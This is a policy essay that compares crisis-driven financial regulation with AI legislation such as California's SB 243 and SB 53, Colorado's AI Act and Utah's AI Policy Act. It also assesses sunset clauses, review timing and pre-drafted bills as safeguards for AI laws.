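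Another criticism is that the law regulates the wrong products. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that SB 243 covers platforms designed for companionship and so misses most of the emotional support people get from AI. This may misread the law, which covers any system capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, with exceptions for products such as customer-service bots and some voice assistants. Business groups opposed the March version partly because they thought it would cover general-purpose models, and the final definition could well include a chatbot like ChatGPT.

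### Four other cases

If crises were the main cause of bad AI laws, laws that legislators passed calmly should have done better, but the record so far is mixed.

| Measure | What prompted it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal) | Cases of people, including teenagers, targeted with fake nude images | Signed May 19, 2025; platforms had a year to set up a removal process |
| SB 53 (California) | A report by experts, after Newsom vetoed an earlier bill | Signed September 29, 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 |
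| Colorado AI Act | No single incident | Signed May 17, 2024; delayed in 2025; repealed and re-enacted in weaker form in May 2026 |
| Waymo freeway ban (California) | Driverless cars that entered a closed stretch of freeway | Imposed November 11, 2026; city service continued |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress didn't need a long inquiry to identify the cause of the harm, because the harm was the image itself. The removal rule resembles an off-the-rack solution, as copyright law has encouraged websites since 1998 to take down material when a rights holder complains. In 2016, Jennifer Urban and colleagues at Berkeley found that nearly 30 percent of the automated copyright complaints they sampled were questionable,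 so Congress had evidence that such a system would lead to wrongful removals. Unlike copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted the material no way to object and doesn't penalise knowingly false complaints. That is a flaw, but it doesn't make the rule quack regulation, because experience with copyright law gives no reason to think that platforms will fail to remove the images.

SB 53 comes closest to the kind of lawmaking Romano recommends. Newsom asked a group of experts for a report, and the legislature then passed a fairly modest law. It requires developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) warned that compute thresholds in similar bills would soon cover many more models than legislators intended. They were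 right that such thresholds would become outdated, but this one may cover too few models instead. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. So even though SB 53 was drafted carefully and without a crisis behind it, it may have begun to miss models it was meant to cover within a year of taking effect.

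Colorado's Act was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The state passed it without a scandal, but it still proved unworkable enough that legislators delayed and then rewrote it. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the new version replaces "onerous audit mandates" with narrower transparency rules. This is evidence against Romano's premise that laws are hard to revise, at least in the states. But Colorado changed the law before it took effect, when companies had not yet spent much on compliance and had little reason to defend it. SB 243 is already in force, so it is a better test of whether a state will correct a rule that companies have built into their products.

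The Waymo order came from regulators and is not a statute. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo says nobody was hurt and reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, but an average over all its driving can't show whether the cars handle freeway closures safely. The order was as quick a reaction as any crisis law, but a mistake would do much less harm because regulators can lift the ban once Waymo shows that it has fixed the fault, without another vote by a legislature.

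### Where finance is a poor guide

Romano's remedies fit AI less well than her criticisms do. She suggested making the Sarbanes-Oxley mandates optional for shareholders, who own the company and can bargain over how its directors run it. A girl whose classmate makes a fake nude image of her has no contract with the company that built the tool and can't bargain with it. An optional rule makes more sense for an adult who chooses to use a companion app. SB 243 requires operators to provide the three-hour reminder "by default", which seems to allow someone to turn it off, but it doesn't specify whether that is the parent or the child.

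Her other remedy was to leave company law to the states, since a company can incorporate elsewhere if a state's rules are bad. AI companies can't avoid a state's AI laws that way. SB 243 applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to a user in California, wherever the company is based, and few firms will give up the state's market. Dickinson and Frazier add that a large state can end up setting rules for the whole country, as California did with a furniture flammability standard that spread potentially toxic chemicals into homes nationwide. A bad Californian rule could therefore do more damage than a small state's bad rule on incorporation. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which the ABA Journal describes, provides a different check by creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In such lawsuits, though, courts decide whether a state had the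 power to pass a rule, not whether the rule works.

Researchers could still learn from differences between state laws. New York requires reminders for users of any age, while California requires them only for known minors. This would allow a comparison of adults in the two states, unless companies adopt the stricter rule everywhere to keep their products simple.

The strongest reason to treat AI differently is that some of the harm is irreversible. Investors can recover at least some of what they lose to an accounting fraud, but a child's death cannot be undone. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) points out that makers of drugs and medical devices must prove safety before they sell, whereas regulators have long let information technology onto the market without such proof. Romano's test puts the burden of evidence on the legislature, which makes sense when a few more years of study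 would cost only money. When children may die in the meantime, a legislature can reasonably adopt an inexpensive precaution before anyone has shown that it works, provided the precaution is itself safe. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, the reminder could increase a suicidal teenager's risk of suicide, which is also irreversible.

Relying on lawsuits instead of a statute also has drawbacks. Dickinson and Frazier want courts to deal with AI harms because lawsuits reveal facts that no legislature could have predicted. Setzer's mother brought such a suit against Character.AI and Google, which agreed to settle it in January 2026. A settlement may compensate a family, but it leaves the public without a trial record or a ruling on what the companies owed her son.

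### Where her warning is stronger

Some of Romano's premises apply more strongly to AI than to finance. Financial products change over years, while a new AI model can replace an old one within months. SB 53's threshold shows how quickly a technical definition can become outdated.

Causes are also harder to establish. By the summer of 2002, Congress knew that executives at Enron and WorldCom had falsified their accounts, even if it chose the wrong remedies. Nobody knows how often chatbots contribute to suicide or prevent it. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that the evidence is more mixed than the public debate suggests and increasingly favourable to chatbots, and that strict rules could drive people in distress towards places with less support. While SB 243 was pending, *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), from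 the technology-policy think tank ITIF, warned that states were acting before they understood the benefits or harms of companions. This uncertainty is a good argument against banning companions but a weaker one against crisis referrals, which could help a suicidal user whether or not the chatbot had contributed to the crisis.

Dynamic uncertainty, Romano's term for the way firms adapt to a rule, may matter most. SB 243's duties to minors apply only when an operator knows that the user is a minor, so an operator can avoid them by not finding out users' ages. Companies may also respond more drastically than the law requires. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025, before the law took effect. The three-hour reminder therefore does little on the service that prompted the law. It may still reach teenagers who reveal their age some other way, but it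 will not reach those who lie about it.

Congress could apply Romano's test to several federal bills before it votes on them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that were pending in early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so Congress could check whether existing evaluations can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, much as nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants. Congress could ask how much those inspectors have caught and whether AI evaluators would have the same access and expertise. The draft would also make developers liable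 for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to third parties, whom Romano's optional rules could not protect.

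## Sunset clauses and other safeguards for AI laws

Legislators could add a sunset clause to almost any AI law, so that the law expires on a set date unless they renew it. Unlike Romano's optional rules, a sunset clause doesn't depend on people bargaining with AI companies. Romano only touched on the idea in 2005, but she explains how it should work in *Regulating in the Dark*.

### Romano's design

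An expiry date would achieve little by itself, because legislators with newer worries could renew the law without examining it. Romano therefore proposes a full procedure:

1. The law expires after five or six years unless Congress re-enacts it.
2. The law states the criteria for its own review. For Dodd-Frank, these could include whether banks had become safer, whether the benefits exceeded the costs, and whether small businesses were paying more for credit.
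3. Congress and the president appoint a panel of outside experts for that particular law. The panel has its own budget, which a fee on the industry could cover, and can obtain information from regulators and firms.
4. The panel recommends that Congress renew, revise or repeal the law.
5. House and Senate committees have a set period to consider the recommendation. If they do nothing, it goes to a floor vote anyway.

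Romano adapted the guaranteed vote from Stephen Breyer, who proposed it for wasteful regulatory programmes before he joined the Supreme Court. Breyer rejected expiry dates because a minority in Congress could end a popular programme by blocking the vote to renew it. In his version, a programme continued unless Congress voted to change it. Romano keeps the expiry date but would limit debate, as Congress does for some budget bills, so that a minority of senators could not hold up the vote. This answers only part of Breyer's worry. Disagreement between the two chambers or a presidential veto, which now make it hard to repeal a bad law, could still cause a good law to lapse.

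Romano also wants regulators to have wider powers to waive a rule for some firms and try an alternative. A firm could apply for a waiver and pay for the evaluation. The regulator would grant it if the change did little harm to the law's purpose, monitor the results, and extend the waiver to other firms if it worked. The review panel could then compare the two approaches.

She acknowledges that this comparison could mislead the panel, because the firms that apply will mostly be those the rule hurts most. Regulators could choose firms by lot instead, but she thinks this would often be politically impossible and would distort competition. The SEC did run a randomised trial in 2004, when it relaxed limits on short selling (selling borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price). The results led it to repeal the rule in 2007. After the financial crisis, opponents of the repeal pressed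 the SEC to restore the rule, and in 2010 it reinstated a limited version. A review panel's findings could be just as easy to set aside after a new scandal.

Congress has used sunset clauses since the nation's founding, so Romano asks why it leaves them out of crisis-driven financial laws. She puts more weight on politics than on businesses' need for predictable rules, since five years covers most financial planning. A sunset clause lets a later Congress remove provisions that would probably have failed on their own, such as Dodd-Frank's shareholder votes on executive pay. Legislators also take pride in their work, especially when a law bears their names.

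The USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, had a sunset clause. No legislator's name was on the law, and its sponsors needed to win over many members of both parties who were uneasy about the new police powers. JOLT Digest similarly argues that an end date can make legislators and the public more willing to accept bold emergency laws. A sunset clause might therefore help a strict AI law pass, which should interest people who, like Gould and Van Loo, expect Congress to pass too few.

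### The objections and the record

John Coffee, who thinks financial reform usually needs a crisis, expects the industry to take over the review and weaken laws that serve the public. Romano replies that this would be harder in a sunset review than in ordinary rulemaking, because Congress would hold public hearings and the media would cover them. But in the same article, she says voters will probably have turned to other concerns by then. If so, the media may have too. Her expert panel is a better answer to Coffee than the hearings are. For an AI law, though, Congress would have to find experts who understand the most advanced models and have no stake in the companies that build them.

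Coffee also argues that agencies repair bad rules as they apply them, so sunset clauses are unnecessary. His main example is the internal-control rules in Sarbanes-Oxley. Romano answers that only Congress could exempt the smallest firms, and that much of what regulators did before then was in response to pressure from legislators. Her argument here is stronger than his. She is less convincing when she says Coffee's two objections are inconsistent because an agency under industry control would not repair laws properly. Such an agency could relax both good and bad rules.

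Spence and Prentice object that Romano has no empirical evidence that sunset clauses do more good than harm. Coffee repeats the point, and finds it ironic that she criticises Congress for adopting mandates without evidence and then proposes one of her own. Romano replies that American states have used sunset reviews for decades and that the few studies of them are favourable, though mostly qualitative.

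In the late 1970s, 35 state legislatures passed sunset laws to review agencies that many people thought wasteful. According to the studies Romano cites, the reviews closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved how others worked. By 1990, enthusiasm had faded because the reviews took so much time and money, particularly in states with part-time legislators. More than 20 states still had some form of review when she wrote. Reviewers sometimes recommend letting a law expire. One committee advised that a law on a development commission should expire in July 2023, according to a list from the Utah State Legislature.

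In 1974, Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, with an expiry date, and it has periodically renewed the commission. Traders have developed many new derivatives since then, so the possibility of expiry evidently didn't stop innovation. But the renewals don't show that reviews improved the commission's rules. Congress also renews temporary tax provisions so routinely that people call them "extenders". Romano sets these aside because their expiry dates exist mainly because of budget rules, but they show that renewal can become a habit.

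Most of the evidence in favour of sunset clauses concerns state agencies, whereas Romano wants to review the substance of large federal laws, which is harder. Whether sunset clauses would work for such laws is undecided by her own test. The studies give no reason to think they would fail, but they don't show that a review would have improved a law like Dodd-Frank.

### Utah's AI Policy Act

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who wrote *How Not to Embarrass the Future* with Dickinson, wants sunset clauses in AI laws. Frazier thinks legislators are biased towards action, and that without an expiry date their early assumptions about AI could become locked in. His example is a law that expires in two years unless the legislature renews it. A column in Newsday also calls for "evidence audits", independent studies that legislators would receive on a fixed schedule, with "automatic triggers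 for amendment" if a law missed its objectives. The audits could find problems well before the expiry date. But a trigger could at most suspend a provision or force a vote, and legislators would still have to write the amendment, so the audits would need something like Romano's guaranteed floor vote to have much effect.

Utah tried an expiry date without most of the other safeguards. Its AI Policy Act, passed as *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (Utah State Legislature, 2024), took effect on May 1, 2024, and created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to study AI and recommend legislation. The office can also sign agreements that temporarily reduce a company's fines, or give it time to correct violations, while the company tests a product. This part of the law was due to expire after one year, on May 1, 2025. The same bill required businesses to disclose their use of generative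 AI in some situations, but put that duty in another part of the state code, with no expiry date. Making the research office temporary and the rule for businesses permanent is nearly the opposite of what Romano recommends.

Utah already had a procedure for sunset reviews. Under the Utah Code's *Guidelines for conduct of review*, a committee considers, among other things, whether a law has achieved its objectives and what harm its expiry would do. But two weeks before the AI Act took effect, the Utah State Legislature's *2024 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2024) listed it among the provisions due for repeal without a required review.

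In 2025, legislators moved the 2024 Act's expiry date to July 1, 2027. The extension bill, the Utah State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), changed only the date and contained no findings or reasons. It went from introduction to final text in 11 days, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025). A second bill that session, the Utah State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), made the same extension and rewrote the disclosure rules. People in licensed occupations had to disclose AI use only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving medical or financial advice. Gluck (2025), in *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, describes both bills as narrowing the 2024 Act, although the first changed only the expiry date.

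The extension looks more like routine than a response to evidence. Legislators may have had some evidence, because the office had to report its findings to a committee before November 30 each year, but neither bill mentions any. They did make real changes to the disclosure rules after less than a year. The approaching expiry date may have helped by putting AI back on the agenda, but the disclosure rules would have stayed in force without a vote. These rules still have no expiry date, as the Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025) lists only the chapter on the office and its programme.

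The Utah State Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) required the office to audit participating companies regularly and let it extend each one-year agreement twice instead of once. An agreement signed in mid-2026 could run until mid-2029, two years after the office is due to close, so legislators presumably expect to renew the Act again. The bill also removed the office's duty to set benchmarks with companies and assess the outcomes. The office must still report on outcomes each year, but without benchmarks legislators will find it harder to judge whether the programme works.

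Utah's agreements resemble Romano's waivers and have the same weakness, since companies choose whether to apply. They also allow more risk, because Romano would grant a waiver only if it did little harm to the law's purpose, while Utah asks whether the possible benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks.

Banta (2026) reported in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today to help lawmakers write* that the office was still letting companies test products in September. In April, the Utah State Legislature's *2026 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2026) had again listed the Act for repeal without review. The Act will lapse on July 1, 2027, unless legislators act in their 2027 session.

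### When to hold the review

Five or six years may be too long to wait before reviewing an AI law. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced a reasoning test in *ARC-AGI-3*, frontier models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If Congress had passed a law with a five-year sunset clause in March 2026, it wouldn't have to vote on renewal until March 2031, more than four years after Astra's score. A rule that depended on what models could not do in March 2026 would have needed review by November, though a ban on fake nude images makes sense however well a model reasons.

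Frazier's two-year sunset could be too short. Regulators had finished only about half of Dodd-Frank's required rules after four years, and Colorado replaced its AI Act two years after passing it, before it had taken effect. If California's SB 243 had included a two-year sunset, it would have expired in October 2027, two years after Governor Newsom signed it. Utah's review procedure requires committees to finish before the calendar year in which a law expires. Under that rule, California would have had to complete its review by the end of 2026, six months before chatbot operators' first annual reports are due. A five-year sunset would have given reviewers three years of reports.

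Romano suggests postponing a review when regulators haven't finished writing the rules. She adds that legislators could reasonably take a long delay as a sign that a rule was a bad idea, since regulators have good reason to meet their deadlines. That inference would be risky for AI laws because companies can cause delays by lobbying, and they would have more reason to do so if a delay counted against the rule. Romano instead expects companies to have less reason to lobby for delay, because the review guarantees them a second chance to make their case.

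Legislators could avoid some of these problems by setting different review and expiry dates for different parts of a law. They could review technical figures, such as the computing threshold in SB 53, every year. Duties that take time to produce evidence, such as crisis referrals, could run for five years, with audits of the evidence during that period.

### Judging a law against rare disasters

A review is hardest when the law is meant to prevent rare disasters. If none has occurred by the expiry date, the law may have worked, or it may never have been needed.

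Suppose an AI disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and a law would halve this to 1 percent if it worked. The chance of five quiet years is 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent, if the law does nothing, and 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent, if it works. Reviewers who began by thinking it equally likely that the law worked or did nothing should, after five quiet years, put the chance that it works at 0.951 / (0.951 + 0.904), or about 51 percent, barely above the 50 percent they started with. If at least one disaster had happened, their estimate should fall to about 34 percent, even though a law that halves the risk will sometimes fail to prevent one. These percentages are invented, but reviewers would learn little from five quiet years about a law meant to prevent any event this rare.

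The costs of the law appear in company accounts every year. If reviewers compared only the costs and benefits they could observe, they would tend to drop laws against rare disasters, including good ones. Bank supervisors partly solve this problem by checking how much capital a bank holds, without waiting for it to fail. AI reviewers could look for similar signs, such as whether companies follow their safety plans, how often evaluators find dangerous behaviour before a model's release, and how many near misses companies report. However, a rise in reported near misses could mean either more danger or better reporting.

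If Congress deadlocks, the law expires under Romano's plan but stays in force under Breyer's until Congress votes to change it. Breyer's version is therefore safer for a law against a rare but irreversible disaster. Expiry makes more sense for a rule that may itself do harm, as some researchers fear SB 243's chatbot reminders could.

### Bills drafted before the crisis

Legislators could also guard against haste by having a bill ready before a crisis. Experts would have time to debate it, and legislators could pass it when a crisis gave them the chance. Chatham House, the London policy institute, proposed this kind of preparation for AI in March 2026, as did Vanderbilt's *After the AI Crash*.

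But policy entrepreneurs work in much the same way to produce the off-the-rack solutions that Romano distrusts. Her most extreme example is the campaign finance law of 2002. The bill had stalled before Enron collapsed, and its supporters used the scandal to get it passed, although Romano points out that Enron's political donations had nothing to do with its failure. Similarly, a group that wanted the government to license large AI models could offer licensing as the answer to a teenager's suicide, a stock market crash or a cyberattack.

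In a footnote to her 2005 article, though, Romano notes two advantages of old proposals. Earlier debates have often prompted research on them, and some firms may already follow the proposed practice, so researchers can compare them with firms that don't. This allowed her to test several of the Sarbanes-Oxley mandates. Drafting a bill in advance avoids her objection if the drafters use the time to gather this kind of evidence and state which kind of failure the bill is meant to prevent. Legislators would then have to check that the crisis was of that kind before passing the bill. If the drafters would offer the same bill after any crisis, they are repeating the practice she criticises.

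A bill can be a poor match for the crisis that prompted it and still be sound, as the 1962 drug-efficacy rule was. Legislators should therefore worry more if a bill lacks evidence than if it came from an earlier debate.

Some measures would help establish the cause of almost any AI incident, such as requiring companies to keep relevant records and give investigators access to the model. Legislators could pass those measures at once and leave more specific rules until the investigators reported. Drafters would also have to keep the bill up to date, especially technical figures like SB 53's computing threshold. They could also choose the criteria for a later sunset review and start collecting data before the crisis, so that reviewers would have a baseline for judging the law's results.
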